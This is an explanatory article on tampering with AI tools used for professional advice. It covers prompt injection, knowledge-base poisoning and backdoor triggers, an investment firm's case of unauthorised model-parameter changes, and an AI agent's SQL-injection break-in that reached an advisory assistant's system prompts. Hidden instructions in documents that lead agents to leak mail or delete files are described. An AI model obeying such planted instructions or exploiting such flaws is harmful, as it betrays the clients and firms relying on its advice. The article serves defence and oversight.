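# Tampering with AI tools used for professional advice

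## What counts as tampering with an AI tool that gives professional advice

Tampering with an AI tool that gives professional advice, also called an integrity attack, is an unauthorised change to the tool's data, model, instructions or software that alters its output. The tool may keep its usual speed and style while giving advice that somebody else chose. Lawyers, accountants, consultants, investment advisers and doctors use AI tools to search documents, draft opinions and answer questions about a client's or patient's position. Many of these tools use a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Others use predictive models that output a number or a category. The subject includes medicine and investment management as well as law and tax because doctors and investment advisers also owe duties to the people they advise.

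### The parts of an advice tool

Suppose a company with 300 employees asks its accountant whether it may claim a tax relief for research spending. Under a rule invented for this example, companies with more than 250 employees cannot claim the relief, so the right answer is no. The accountant types the question into the firm's AI tool, and several separate parts of the tool shape the draft answer.

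The model's behaviour depends on stored numbers called parameters, also known as weights in a neural network. Developers, usually outside the advisory firm, set them by training the model on large amounts of text. For example, the accounting firm KPMG's internal AI platform, Workbench, runs models from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Meta, according to Scottish Financial News' *KPMG Australia slashes two weeks of tax advice work into single day*.

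The model receives a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, before it receives any user's question. These prompts can be long. KPMG's Australian arm used Workbench to build TaxBot, which drafts tax advice. According to TechRadar's *Think your ChatGPT queries are long?*, TaxBot's prompt is 100 pages long and took a dedicated team months to produce. A reader could easily miss one altered sentence in a prompt of that length.

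The tool then looks up the law in a document store called the knowledge base. Software searches it for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model with the question, a step known as retrieval. TaxBot's knowledge base holds Australia's tax code and years of partners' written advice, which had been scattered across their laptops. The tool may give wrong answers when the knowledge base lacks the relevant material. *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), points out that the UK government's GOV.UK Chat draws on the tax authority's public guidance but not its manuals, and so may not suit complex questions.

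Some assistants also keep notes from earlier conversations, called memory, and use them in later ones. The accountant may upload documents too, in this case the client's payroll summary. Ordinary software runs the search, assembles the text for the model and displays the reply. The last step is human review, in which the accountant reads the draft and decides what to send. AAT's *Topical Guidance covering the application of PCRT* (2026), which applies the UK tax profession's conduct rules to AI, mentions tax return software that users can configure to make human review optional.

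In its simplest form the draft is a function of four things:

y = f(q, θ, s, r)

Here q is the question, θ the model parameters, s the system prompt, r the retrieved text and y the draft reply. The retrieved text comes from a search of the knowledge base K, written r = R(q, K), so a false passage in K affects the advice only if the search returns it for this question. Memory and uploaded documents are further inputs, and someone could also alter f and R, which are software. Changing any one of these alone can change the advice from "no" to "yes".

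| Part | In the working tool | A change that could produce "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Gives the headcount as 300 | Altered software passes it to the model as 200 |
| Model parameters | Apply the limit they are given | Someone retrains the model to approve claims for this relief |
| System prompt | Tells the model to follow the legislation | A new line tells it to settle doubts in favour of a claim |
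| Knowledge base | States a limit of 250 | A planted passage states a limit of 500 |
| Memory | Holds the client's name and year end | A false note records that the client already qualifies |
| Uploaded document | Lists 300 employees | Hidden text tells the model to treat the client as eligible |
| Search software | Returns the rule now in force | It returns a repealed rule with a higher limit |
| Human review | The accountant catches a wrong draft | A changed setting sends drafts out unread |

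Each change in the table could produce a "yes", but none is certain to. A model that learned the true limit in training may repeat it despite a false passage. A generative tool may also respond differently when a user submits the same prompt again, as AAT notes. Strictly, f gives a probability for each possible reply, so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted. For example, an untouched tool might wrongly answer "yes" in 2% of runs, and a planted passage might raise that to 60%. A wrong "yes" is then thirty times more likely from the altered tool. But if attackers have altered only one tool in a thousand, about 97% of wrong "yes" answers still come from untouched tools.

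### Theft, outages and ordinary mistakes

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks on AI systems mainly by the attacker's goal. In an availability breakdown, users cannot get timely access to the system, so the accountant has no draft on the day of a filing deadline. In a privacy compromise, someone obtains restricted information, such as the client's payroll file, but the draft still correctly reads "no". In an integrity violation, the attacker forces the system to produce output that serves their objective.

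The same technique can serve more than one of these goals. LLRX's *Prompt Injection*, an article for lawyers, describes an instruction inside an ordinary document that makes an AI agent (a tool that takes actions as well as writing text) search a mailbox for one client's correspondence, send it to a stranger and delete the working files. The purpose here is theft, but the same method would work equally well to change a piece of advice.

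Authorised changes are not tampering, even when they alter the advice. In its *Guidelines for using generative artificial intelligence if you're a software developer*, HMRC, the UK tax authority, expects developers to keep updating their code and data sources as legislation, case law and official guidance change. If Parliament raised the limit to 500, the tool's answer should change. A changed answer therefore can't be the test of tampering. Someone has to know who was allowed to make the change, which is possible only if the firm or its supplier keeps a record of approvals.

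A model's own errors are the easiest thing to confuse with an attack. Language models produce hallucinations, which HMRC describes as information that appears to make sense but is factually incorrect or made up. Invented case citations are the familiar example, and AAT uses *Harber v HMRC*, a 2023 tax tribunal decision, to warn its members to confirm that a cited case exists. In a later dispute, where nobody had altered the AI tool, the tribunal held that a regulated firm's failure to check AI output carefully enough amounted to professional incompetence, as *SME Tax Update* (2026) reports. GOV.UK Chat also fell short of full accuracy without anyone interfering with it. According to the consumer organisation Which?, it scored 90% in its final testing.

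Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their taxonomy, since no adversary causes them. Advisers will find it harder to tell these flaws from tampering. If a tool is already wrong one time in ten, colleagues will put a strange answer down to the usual cause, which makes an attack harder to notice. LLRX gives lawyers the standard advice on hallucinations, which is to check citations and propositions against authoritative sources, but this may not reveal tampering either. An accountant who opens the legislation will find the true limit of 250, but one who clicks through to the cited passage in the firm's own library, after someone has altered it, will find 500 and take the answer as confirmed.

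Attackers can also try repeatedly. LLRX calculates the risk for defences that stop 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 gets through is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Independence is a simplification, since a filter that misses or catches one wording will probably do the same with every copy of it. Still, an attacker can keep sending documents until the one answer that matters comes out wrong, whereas a model's random mistakes don't target any particular answer.

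### Prompt injection, poisoning and backdoors

Prompt injection means placing text in material a model reads so that the model treats the text as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV against the job's requirements. The candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply.

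The weakness arises because the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the CV all reach the language model as one run of tokens, or word fragments, and the model predicts the next token from everything before it. Nothing marks some tokens as instructions and others as material to analyse. Older software had a related flaw called SQL injection, where text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. David C argues that no equivalent fix may ever exist for language models, and that designers should limit the damage a manipulated model can do.

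It is less clear how often this happens in practice. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks from language models, for the third year running. That ranking reflects practitioners' judgement of the danger, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that recorded incidents remain relatively few. The low count is some reassurance, but successful injections may go unrecorded because the only sign the user sees can be a slightly odd answer.

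Poisoning means planting false or manipulated material in training data, a knowledge base or an assistant's memory. The material need not contain an instruction; a false statement that the limit is 500 is enough. Usage varies. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues limits poisoning to the training stage, though their list of attacks also includes "knowledge base poisoning". *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, by the law firm Penningtons, also counts accidental corruption of training data. Such accidents can do just as much harm, but they are data-quality problems with no culprit to find.

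A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor could answer every question about the relief correctly except those that mention a particular promoter of tax schemes, to which it would always answer yes. Attackers can create backdoors by poisoning training data or by changing the parameters directly. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would soon become suspicious. Because the trigger is rare, a firm can also test the model on a hundred ordinary tax questions and see nothing wrong.

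### Who could make the change

An insider is someone with legitimate access who makes a change they are not permitted to make. A librarian can edit the knowledge base, an engineer can rewrite the system prompt, and at a firm that trains its own models, a researcher may be able to change the parameters. The motive need not be hostile. An engineer who rewords the system prompt without approval has made an unauthorised change even if they sincerely believe the new version is better, and if the advice changes, the firm has the same problem as if the engineer had meant harm.

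Some official wording does not obviously cover tampering by a firm's own employees. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, as the law firm Lewis Silkin quotes it, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, and Recital 76 refers to "malicious third parties".

An outside intruder starts with no access, but one who steals an employee's login can reach whatever that employee could. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying computer platform to conventional cybersecurity, but that distinction doesn't matter to a client who receives the wrong advice.

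The opposing party in a lawsuit or negotiation can usually influence the other side's AI tool only through the documents it sends, but that is enough for prompt injection. The party needs no password and very little knowledge of the tool, because it can hide instructions in a document on the guess that a language model will read it. The change is unauthorised because the right to send a document does not include the right to give instructions to the other side's model.

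Suppliers have access to the parameters, training data and software components before the firm receives them. According to Penningtons, bad data can get in through purchased datasets, text copied from the web, a firm's own files used for further training, employee feedback, and updates that bring in new data sources. A supplier may itself be the victim of tampering further up the supply chain. Tampering at the supplier level is the hardest for the advisory firm to check for, because much of what it would need to inspect belongs to another company.

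Vendors, such as a company that earns fees on relief claims, can also publish web pages that an assistant may read, and they may be able to use such pages or links to plant entries in its memory. AAT describes a tool that picks up an aggressive tax scheme from a promoter's website and includes it in a client report. If the site only advertised the scheme to human readers, that was ordinary marketing, and the tool used a poor source without anyone tampering with it. It would be an attack if the page contained hidden text addressed to the model.

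### Wrong advice and broken rules

Inaccurate advice and non-compliance overlap, but they are separate failures. An accountant could get a correct answer by pasting a client's payroll file into a public chatbot, but according to AAT, putting client data into a publicly available tool is likely to breach confidentiality unless the client has consented.

An accountant can also take reasonable care and still give wrong advice. Suppose the statute is unclear on whether agency staff count towards the 250. The accountant researches the point, tells the client that the law is uncertain and recommends a claim, which a court later rejects. The accountant may still have met their professional duties, which generally require reasonable skill and care. AAT similarly says members should treat AI output as the work of a less experienced junior colleague, review it sceptically and remain accountable for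 the result.

An attacker can make the advice false by changing the limit in the knowledge base, or incomplete by deleting the system prompt's instruction to flag uncertain law. The deletion could leave every remaining sentence of the draft accurate, while the client no longer learns of a risk that AAT expects the adviser to disclose. A reviewer who checks each statement against the legislation would catch the false limit but could easily overlook the missing warning.

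## Two Sigma: an employee changes the parameters of live investment models

Two Sigma is a New York investment manager that uses computer models to choose trades. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sanctioned it for leaving those models open to tampering. Between 2021 and 2023 one employee repeatedly changed the parameters of models that the firm was already using to trade clients' money.

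The tool in this case is a predictive model rather than a chatbot. It uses market data to forecast, for example, a share's return over the coming days, and the firm's systems combine many such forecasts into orders to buy and sell. US law treats a firm that manages portfolios this way as an investment adviser, so its trades correspond to the accountant's letter in the earlier example. But nobody drafts and rereads a letter before each trade, so a change to a model's parameters at noon can start to change the client's holdings that afternoon.

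The facts come from an SEC order and from allegations in later court cases. The January 2025 order settled the SEC's case against Two Sigma, which consented to it without admitting or denying wrongdoing, as the law firm Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint* explains. The order binds Two Sigma and makes no finding against the employee. Later in 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors brought separate cases against a former researcher, Jian Wu, and no court has ruled on their allegations.

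### Parameters outside the controlled file

A model at Two Sigma consisted of code, which set out a calculation, and the parameters used in that calculation. The firm kept the code in a controlled file, so an employee could not simply open a live model and rewrite it. An older kind of model had a few dozen parameters, which could be stored in the same file and protected in the same way.

Machine-learning models have far more parameters, because a training program sets them from data instead of a person choosing each one. According to the order, the parameters of these models outgrew the controlled file, and the firm moved them to a database. Many employees could edit that database and so change what the code produced, even though the code itself was still controlled.

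Suppose the controlled file contains the instruction "multiply last week's return by k" and the database holds k = 0.2. Changing k to −0.2 reverses the sign of every forecast, so the model recommends selling what it previously recommended buying. A colleague who compares the controlled file with the approved version will find no difference. The firm had in effect approved both the calculation and the numbers used in it, but afterwards it protected only the calculation.

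### From the first warnings to discovery

Employees reported that numerous colleagues had unrestricted access to the database of parameters, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). The SEC's order dates their warnings to 2019, and Carlton Fields notes that they went to senior management. The firm took four years to deal with the problem.

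In May 2022 an employee accidentally overwrote parameters in the database. Until then, the risk described in the 2019 warnings had been theoretical. The accident showed that an employee could also overwrite a live model on purpose.

Two Sigma also had a ticket system for parameter changes, but employees' requests were carried out without review. A ticket system can be a strong control because it separates the person who wants a change from the person who makes it. Two Sigma's system recorded each request, but the procedure included no check on whether the change was a good idea or matched the strategy the firm had approved.

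The employee made dozens of unauthorised changes, according to the order, and they materially affected 14 live trading models. According to Carlton Fields, the employee or his direct reports had developed all 14 models. This helps to explain how the changes could go unnoticed for so long, because a model's developers are best placed to see that it is behaving oddly, and here the developers were the employee and people who answered to him. Two Sigma discovered the changes in August 2023 and told its investors that October.

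### How one parameter can make a portfolio bet twice

A firm with many models wants each new one to add information the others lack. If a new model repeats an existing forecast, trading on both doubles the stake on the same forecast. Modellers therefore use decorrelation, which subtracts from a new forecast whatever an existing forecast already predicts.

The following illustration is not Two Sigma's formula. Let b be an existing forecast and let a new signal be

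a = 0.6b + 0.8e

where e is the part of the new signal that is really new. Both b and e have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with each other. The variance of a is then 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and its correlation with b is 0.6. The model passes on a decorrelated forecast d, using a parameter k:

d = a − kb

With k = 0.6, the subtraction removes all of b and leaves d = 0.8e, which has a correlation of 0 with the existing forecast. If someone sets k to 0, d equals a and the correlation rises to 0.6. A portfolio that adds d to b at equal weight then bets on b twice, through both the old model and the new one.

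| | k = 0.6 (approved) | k = 0 (altered) |
|---|---|---|
| New model's forecast, d | 0.8e | 0.6b + 0.8e |
| Correlation of d with b | 0 | 0.6 |
| Combined forecast, b + d | b + 0.8e | 1.6b + 0.8e |
| Share of the combined variance due to b | 61% | 80% |

For a share with b = 2 (a strong buy) and e = −0.5 (a mild doubt), the approved model gives d = −0.4. This lowers the combined forecast to 1.6, so the firm buys less of the share than it would have without the new model. The altered model gives d = 0.8, which raises the combined forecast to 2.8, so the firm buys more when it should have bought less.

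The effect grows with the number of models. Suppose 14 new signals, each with its own independent e, all overlap with the same b in this way, and the portfolio weights them equally. With decorrelation on, b accounts for about 10% of the variance of the combined forecast. With it off in all 14, b accounts for about 91%. The firm would believe it had fifteen separate signals, but nearly all its money would be following b. Real models would overlap less neatly than this, and a risk system might reduce the total position, but that would not restore the lost diversification.

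Someone might make a model less original because the altered model can look better. Suppose b has a correlation of 0.05 with shares' later returns, which is respectable in this business, and e has a correlation of only 0.01. The approved forecast, which is just e rescaled, also scores 0.01. The altered one scores 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.038, nearly four times as much, and all of the improvement comes from b. A firm that pays researchers for predictive power and assumes decorrelation is still working will reward the new model's author for the old model's predictive power.

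The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), a summary of its complaint, alleges that Wu told Two Sigma his models were producing unique forecasts when his changes had made them effectively replicate the forecasts of the firm's other models. Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm* describes the alleged deception as a false impression of unique "alpha", meaning return that comes from skill rather than from the general movement of the market.

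### Who gained and who lost

The order records more than $400 million of overperformance in some client accounts and about $165 million of underperformance in others. Both figures are relative to what the accounts would have earned had the models run as intended, so an account that underperformed could still have made money. Hedgeweek's *Two Sigma values rogue researcher gains and losses at $620m* cites a Wall Street Journal report of Two Sigma's earlier estimate, which was $450 million in gains and $170 million in losses. The $620 million in the headline is the sum of the two, so it measures the total deviation from intended performance rather than the total lost.

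On either set of figures, gains exceeded losses by well over $200 million. But an adviser owes its duties to each client separately, and one client's gains do not compensate another whose account fell short. Nor does the surplus show that the altered models were better. A portfolio that doubles its stake on one forecast does well when the forecast is right and badly when it is wrong. The clients had agreed to a strategy with a particular level of risk, and for almost two years some of them had a different strategy.

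The split of gains and losses further damaged the firm's reputation. According to Hedgeweek, the funds that gained were ones where employees invest alongside outsiders, while clients bore most of the losses. In their summaries of the charges, the authorities describe a researcher who wanted higher pay, not one who was steering profits to colleagues, though the outcome looks like favouritism.

Two Sigma voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts, and agreed to civil penalties totalling $90 million. The SEC also found that the firm had violated Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids companies to impede people who want to report possible wrongdoing to the regulator, so the penalties were not for weak model controls alone.

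### Why the deceived firm was still in breach

Prosecutors describe Two Sigma as the target of the fraud and say it paid millions of dollars for work that was not what it seemed. The SEC still found that the firm had violated the antifraud provisions of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 and the Act's compliance rule. Both findings are based on how the firm handled a risk it already knew about.

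An investment adviser is a fiduciary, which means it must put its clients' interests ahead of its own. That obligation includes a duty of care, which requires the adviser to give advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives, and to keep monitoring the account where the relationship calls for it. If a firm invests by model, its duty of care has to cover the models. Clients rely on the firm to trade on the models it tested and approved, and it cannot promise to do so if many employees can change them unseen.

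The employee's concealment explains why the firm did not know about these particular changes, but not why the database was open in the first place or why it stayed open after staff had complained. "Doing nothing for years is not the answer," said Sanjay Wadhwa, then acting head of enforcement at the SEC, when the agency announced the settlement.

The terms "antifraud" and "wilful" do not imply here that Two Sigma's managers set out to cheat anyone. One of the Act's antifraud provisions, section 206(2), covers conduct that operates as a fraud on clients even if the adviser was merely negligent. The SEC described the violations as wilful, but in orders of this kind the word means only that the firm intended to do what it did, whether or not it knew it was breaking the law.

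The compliance rule, Rule 206(4)-7, requires a registered adviser to adopt and carry out written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Act by the firm and the people it supervises, to review those policies at least once a year, and to appoint a chief compliance officer. An adviser can breach the rule without any client losing money. An adviser that ran client money through the 14 models without reasonable written controls over who could change them could have been in breach even if nobody had ever touched them. Three annual reviews should have fallen due between the 2019 warnings and the end of 2022, and each was a chance to check who could edit the parameters.

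No employer can stop every dishonest employee, particularly a highly skilled one who built the system he is abusing, and the law doesn't require it. Both the duty of care and the compliance rule require only reasonable steps, so a firm with sound controls that an ingenious insider defeated would have a decent defence. Two Sigma's position was much weaker because of the 2019 warnings. Without those warnings and the 2022 accident, the SEC would have had to argue that the firm should have spotted the danger unprompted. It could have done so, since controlling who can write to a production database is ordinary practice in software, but the case would have been harder to bring. Lawyers, accountants and doctors answer to different rules, though what the firm knew is likely to come up for them too.

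If written warnings make a firm's legal position worse, a manager may prefer not to receive any. The compliance rule reduces this incentive, because a firm that never looks for weaknesses breaches the rule by failing to carry out a proper annual review.

### The charges against Jian Wu

On 11 September 2025 the SEC sued Wu in federal court in Manhattan, and the court unsealed an indictment against him the same day. The civil complaint covers November 2021 to August 2023 and at least 14 models that Wu had created or helped to create. The SEC alleges that his changes made Two Sigma trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies. It accuses him of violating the main federal prohibitions on securities fraud, section 10(b) of the 1934 Securities Exchange Act and section 17(a) of the 1933 Securities Act. It wants him to give up his gains with interest,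 pay a penalty and stay out of the investment advice business.

The indictment charges Wu with one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, and each carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, also alleges that Wu secretly tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release, and that when the firm uncovered the scheme, he made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones. Prosecutors say he spent part of the proceeds on a Manhattan apartment. The government wants to seize it, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025).

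The alleged motive was pay. By his own account, Wu earned $4.2 million in 2020, $2.8 million in 2021 and about $23 million in 2022. An eightfold rise in one year fits the prosecution's case, but would also fit an exceptional year for a researcher at a firm that pays for results. The figures show how much money was at stake in the firm's assessment of his models, but not whether he earned it honestly.

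Wu made his fullest public reply in December 2023, before the charges. He petitioned a New York state court to make Two Sigma name the people who had spoken about him to investors and journalists, so that he could bring defamation claims in arbitration. According to Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Researcher Fights Hedge Fund Over Blame for US$170 Mil Loss*, he blamed the losses on the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions. He argued that researchers routinely changed their models after release to fix technical faults, update data or improve efficiency, and that no formal policy required them to get approval. He also said that the firm's portfolio management and trading group, not he, decided which models to use and how much weight to give each. Two Sigma called his claim frivolous. The petition was over by the end of 2024, according to West Side Spirit.

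The complaint about controls has considerable support in the SEC's order, which found that many people could edit the parameters and that the firm had no adequate policy governing those edits. Wu also blamed the lack of an adequate policy on a feud between the firm's founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel. Two Sigma had told the SEC in March 2023 that its management committee could not agree on a number of topics. This makes Wu's explanation plausible, but does not establish that model controls were among those topics.

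Weak controls don't make every unapproved change innocent, however. A researcher may fix a data fault without approval and deceive nobody, but one who switches off decorrelation to raise his bonus is being deceptive. The allegations about misleading test data and the later cover-up are therefore important to the prosecution, because a jury that accepted them would find it hard to see the changes as routine maintenance. Without proof of those allegations, Wu's account of a workplace where everybody adjusted their own models would be more persuasive.

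His point about weighting is weaker than it first appears, because the portfolio group can only choose sensible weights if it knows what it is weighting. In the illustration, somebody who believes the new forecast is independent of b will give it more money than somebody who knows that it largely repeats b. The group shares some responsibility if it never compared the two live forecasts, which would have revealed a correlation of 0.6, but the statement it failed to catch was still false.

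As of early December 2026, there was no public report of an arrest, plea or judgment in either case. Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive when they announced the indictment. A federal criminal trial cannot ordinarily begin without the defendant present, so the criminal case may stall while he is absent. He is presumed innocent, and prosecutors cautioned in their announcement that every fact taken from the indictment is only an allegation.

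### Matching each live change to an approval

Wu's defence exposes a difficulty with the idea of tampering, because an employee can argue that nothing he did was unauthorised if his firm never set out who must authorise what. The SEC could easily call the changes unauthorised in an order to which the firm agreed, but proving it against an individual who disputes it is harder. A written approval policy would have made that much easier.

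Such a policy also makes a simple check possible. The database keeps a log of every change to a live model, with the time, the user, the parameter and the old and new values. Separately, the firm keeps a list of the changes it has approved. Each day somebody who does not build models compares the two. A change passes if there is an earlier approval for the same model, the same parameter and the same new value, from a person other than the one who asked for it. Anything left over needs an explanation. An invented day's log might look like this:

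| Change in the live database | What the firm's records hold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, k from 0.60 to 0.58 | A second researcher approved 0.58 the day before | Passes |
| Model B, k from 0.60 to 0.06 | A second researcher approved 0.66 | Fails: probably a typing error |
| Model C, k from 0.60 to 0 | A ticket requests the change, with no reviewer | Fails: nobody approved it |
| Model D, k from 0.60 to 0 | Nothing | Fails: nobody asked or approved |

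Model B shows that the check catches accidents like the May 2022 overwrite as well as misconduct. But if Two Sigma had compared the log with its tickets, the change to Model C would have passed because it had a ticket, so the check also depends on sound approval decisions.

The check is useful largely because it is fast. By the SEC's dates, the alleged changes to Wu's models went on for about 21 months. A working daily comparison would have flagged the first change the next morning, when restoring the old value would have undone most of the harm.

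The log is reliable only if the people whose changes it records cannot edit it. Otherwise, an insider can change both the parameters and the log. Retraining a machine-learning model can alter thousands of parameters at once, too many for a reviewer to judge one by one. In that case, it is sensible to approve the training run as a whole, including its data and settings. The firm then needs to confirm that the live parameters are the ones the run produced, and digital signatures and behavioural tests can help with this.

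Matching live models against approved ones would not have addressed the allegation about test data. If a researcher wins approval for a model by testing it on misleading data, the live version matches the approved one exactly, but the approval itself is flawed. The remedy is to have someone other than the researcher choose the data and run the test.

A firm also can't simply switch the check on, because a missing approval can point to a dishonest change only once honest changes go through approval. If Wu is right that unapproved changes were common at Two Sigma, a comparison made in 2022 would have flagged his changes along with those of many colleagues who were fixing ordinary faults, and an investigator would have had little reason to look at his first.

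## McKinsey's Lilli and xAI's Grok: who can rewrite an assistant's instructions

At Two Sigma, an employee changed what the models did by editing numbers in a database. A language-model assistant also has written instructions, called a system prompt, and anyone who can edit them can change the assistant's answers by writing plain English. In 2026, a security company said it could have rewritten the instructions of Lilli, an assistant for consultants at McKinsey, although there is no sign that anyone did. In 2025, someone rewrote the instructions of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, twice without approval.

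### What Lilli's system prompts control

The consulting firm McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023. FStech's *McKinsey working to fix flaws in AI system after hack* reports that, according to McKinsey's website, 72% of the firm uses the tool and it processes more than half a million prompts a month. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* reports that consultants use it to plan strategy, analyse data and prepare presentations for clients. A client may therefore receive Lilli's advice in a slide deck with a consultant's name on it.

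In early 2025 Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's chief technology and platform officer, told the technology news site The Stack how Lilli answers questions. Software searches the firm's documents by meaning and by keyword, and a re-ranking model refines the results. After a further relevance check, Lilli writes an answer from the remaining passages and cites the documents they came from.

The system prompts matter most at that last step. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* says they set how Lilli answers, how it cites sources and what it refuses to do. Jon Iwry, in Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), adds that they shape how Lilli evaluates risk and analyses deals. Lilli could therefore give opposite recommendations from the same ten passages under two versions of a prompt, with accurate citations in both cases.

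In the notation used earlier, y = f(q, θ, s, r), an edit to the system prompt changes only s. Changing θ means retraining the model, which takes data, computing time and expertise. Changing f means releasing new software, which most firms test and have a colleague review first. But the software fetches the current text of s from wherever the firm keeps it, so an edit takes effect at the next fetch.

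Companies value this speed. In July 2025 xAI found that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it would search for what Musk or the company had said on the subject. The main fix seems to have been a line added to the model's instructions telling it to rely on its own analysis, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded. xAI had authorised that edit, but an attacker with access to the instructions can change them just as fast.

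### How CodeWall got into the database

CodeWall sells automated security testing, and its founder, Paul Price, says he is its only employee. On 28 February 2026, its AI agent began probing Lilli from the internet without a login. It found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where Lilli's software accepts requests from other programs. Twenty-two of them did not require authentication.

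One of the 22 wrote users' searches to the database and had an SQL injection flaw, the older weakness that David C compares with prompt injection. According to CodeWall, Lilli's programmers had kept the search terms separate from the database command, but the software still built part of the command from the labels attached to those terms. The agent found clues in the error messages about how to exploit the flaw, and after fifteen attempts it began to receive live data.

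CodeWall says the agent had full read and write access to the production database within two hours. Price told The Stack the agent had used $20 of AI tokens. He also said McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. Lilli had been in use for about that long, so the flaw may be newer than he suggests.

CodeWall reported the problem on 1 March, McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day, and CodeWall published its account on 9 March. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, said these were classic software failures that happened to reach an AI system. That seems right, because an intruder needed no knowledge of language models to get in and very little to misuse what was there.

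### What CodeWall could reach, read and change

CodeWall's large figures describe what its agent could reach. It published much less about what the agent read.

| Material | What CodeWall says it could reach | What it appears to have read |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million, in plain text | Some live records, but CodeWall gives no number |
| Staff files | 728,000 | File names |
| Knowledge base | 3.68 million passages | Unclear |
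| System prompts and model settings | 95 configurations for 12 types of model | Enough to describe their contents |

A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the firm stored the files themselves separately and that they were never at risk.

Nobody has reported any change to this material or any altered advice. CodeWall says it did only what it needed to confirm the flaws, and that the agent, without being told to, stopped trying to open files once it had discovered the problem.

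CodeWall never makes clear that the 95 configurations are the same thing as Lilli's editable system prompts. It lists the configurations among things its agent found beyond the database, then says the system prompts were in the same database. Rai and Iwry, commenting later, both merge the two statements and refer to 95 writable prompts.

CodeWall also published no proof that it could edit a prompt. The open endpoint did write to the database, because it saved searches. But database permissions can allow a search feature to add rows to a table of searches without allowing it to change the table of prompts. If Lilli's search feature had sweeping permissions, as CodeWall says, an attacker could have rewritten the assistant's instructions using this flaw alone. With narrower permissions, the same flaw might have exposed a lot of data but left the instructions safe. A responsible tester has good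 reason not to test this by changing a live prompt, but CodeWall could have published the permissions it found.

### McKinsey's statement and CodeWall's critics

McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. It told The Stack that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data or clients' confidential information.

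This is hard to reconcile with 46.5 million messages about strategy and client work being accessible. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, a sceptical commentary based on the public evidence, offers the most likely explanation. It suggests that CodeWall was counting what anyone could have accessed, while McKinsey was describing what its investigators could show someone had accessed, so both statements could be true.

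The commentary accepts that the vulnerability was probably real but disputes its scale. CodeWall published no screenshots or similar proof, and its totals may count database rows rather than records the agent retrieved. One figure fits that reading, since CodeWall describes 57,000 user accounts as every employee on the platform but puts McKinsey's workforce at about 43,000. Former employees' accounts might explain the difference.

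The commentary also questions the two-hour figure, because extracting data through a flaw of this kind is usually slow. Another doubt is whether McKinsey's policy on reporting security flaws gave CodeWall permission to test Lilli. Price considers the policy explicit authorisation. He also says that McKinsey's staff read and amended CodeWall's post before it appeared. If so, the firm could have objected to the figures, which makes outright invention unlikely, although amending the post does not mean that McKinsey vouched for it. CodeWall also had something to sell, and its post ends with an invitation to prospective customers.

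McKinsey's statement covers the confidentiality of client data but does not mention the system prompts, which is the more serious gap for anyone who relies on Lilli's advice. An intruder could have altered a prompt without opening any client files. Iwry suggests that after an incident like this, a firm should ask whether anyone altered the model's behaviour and whether it needs to recheck earlier outputs. McKinsey may well have asked both questions in private.

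### Whether an edited prompt leaves a trace

CodeWall claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". The *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* commentary calls this too absolute, because detection depends on whether the database logs changes, whether the firm keeps earlier versions and whether anything monitors the tool for odd behaviour. The criticism is sound, since a database can log every edit and a web server usually records requests, which here would include the run of errors that the agent provoked. CodeWall's claim holds for a firm that monitors only its program files, because editing a row in a database doesn't change them. Two Sigma had a similar weakness when it controlled changes to its code but not to its parameters.

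A log can also record an edit without identifying who made it. An assistant's software normally connects to the database under its own account, so an edit made through a flaw in the software would be logged under that account and look routine. The log becomes useful when somebody matches each edit to an approval, as in the daily comparison described for Two Sigma.

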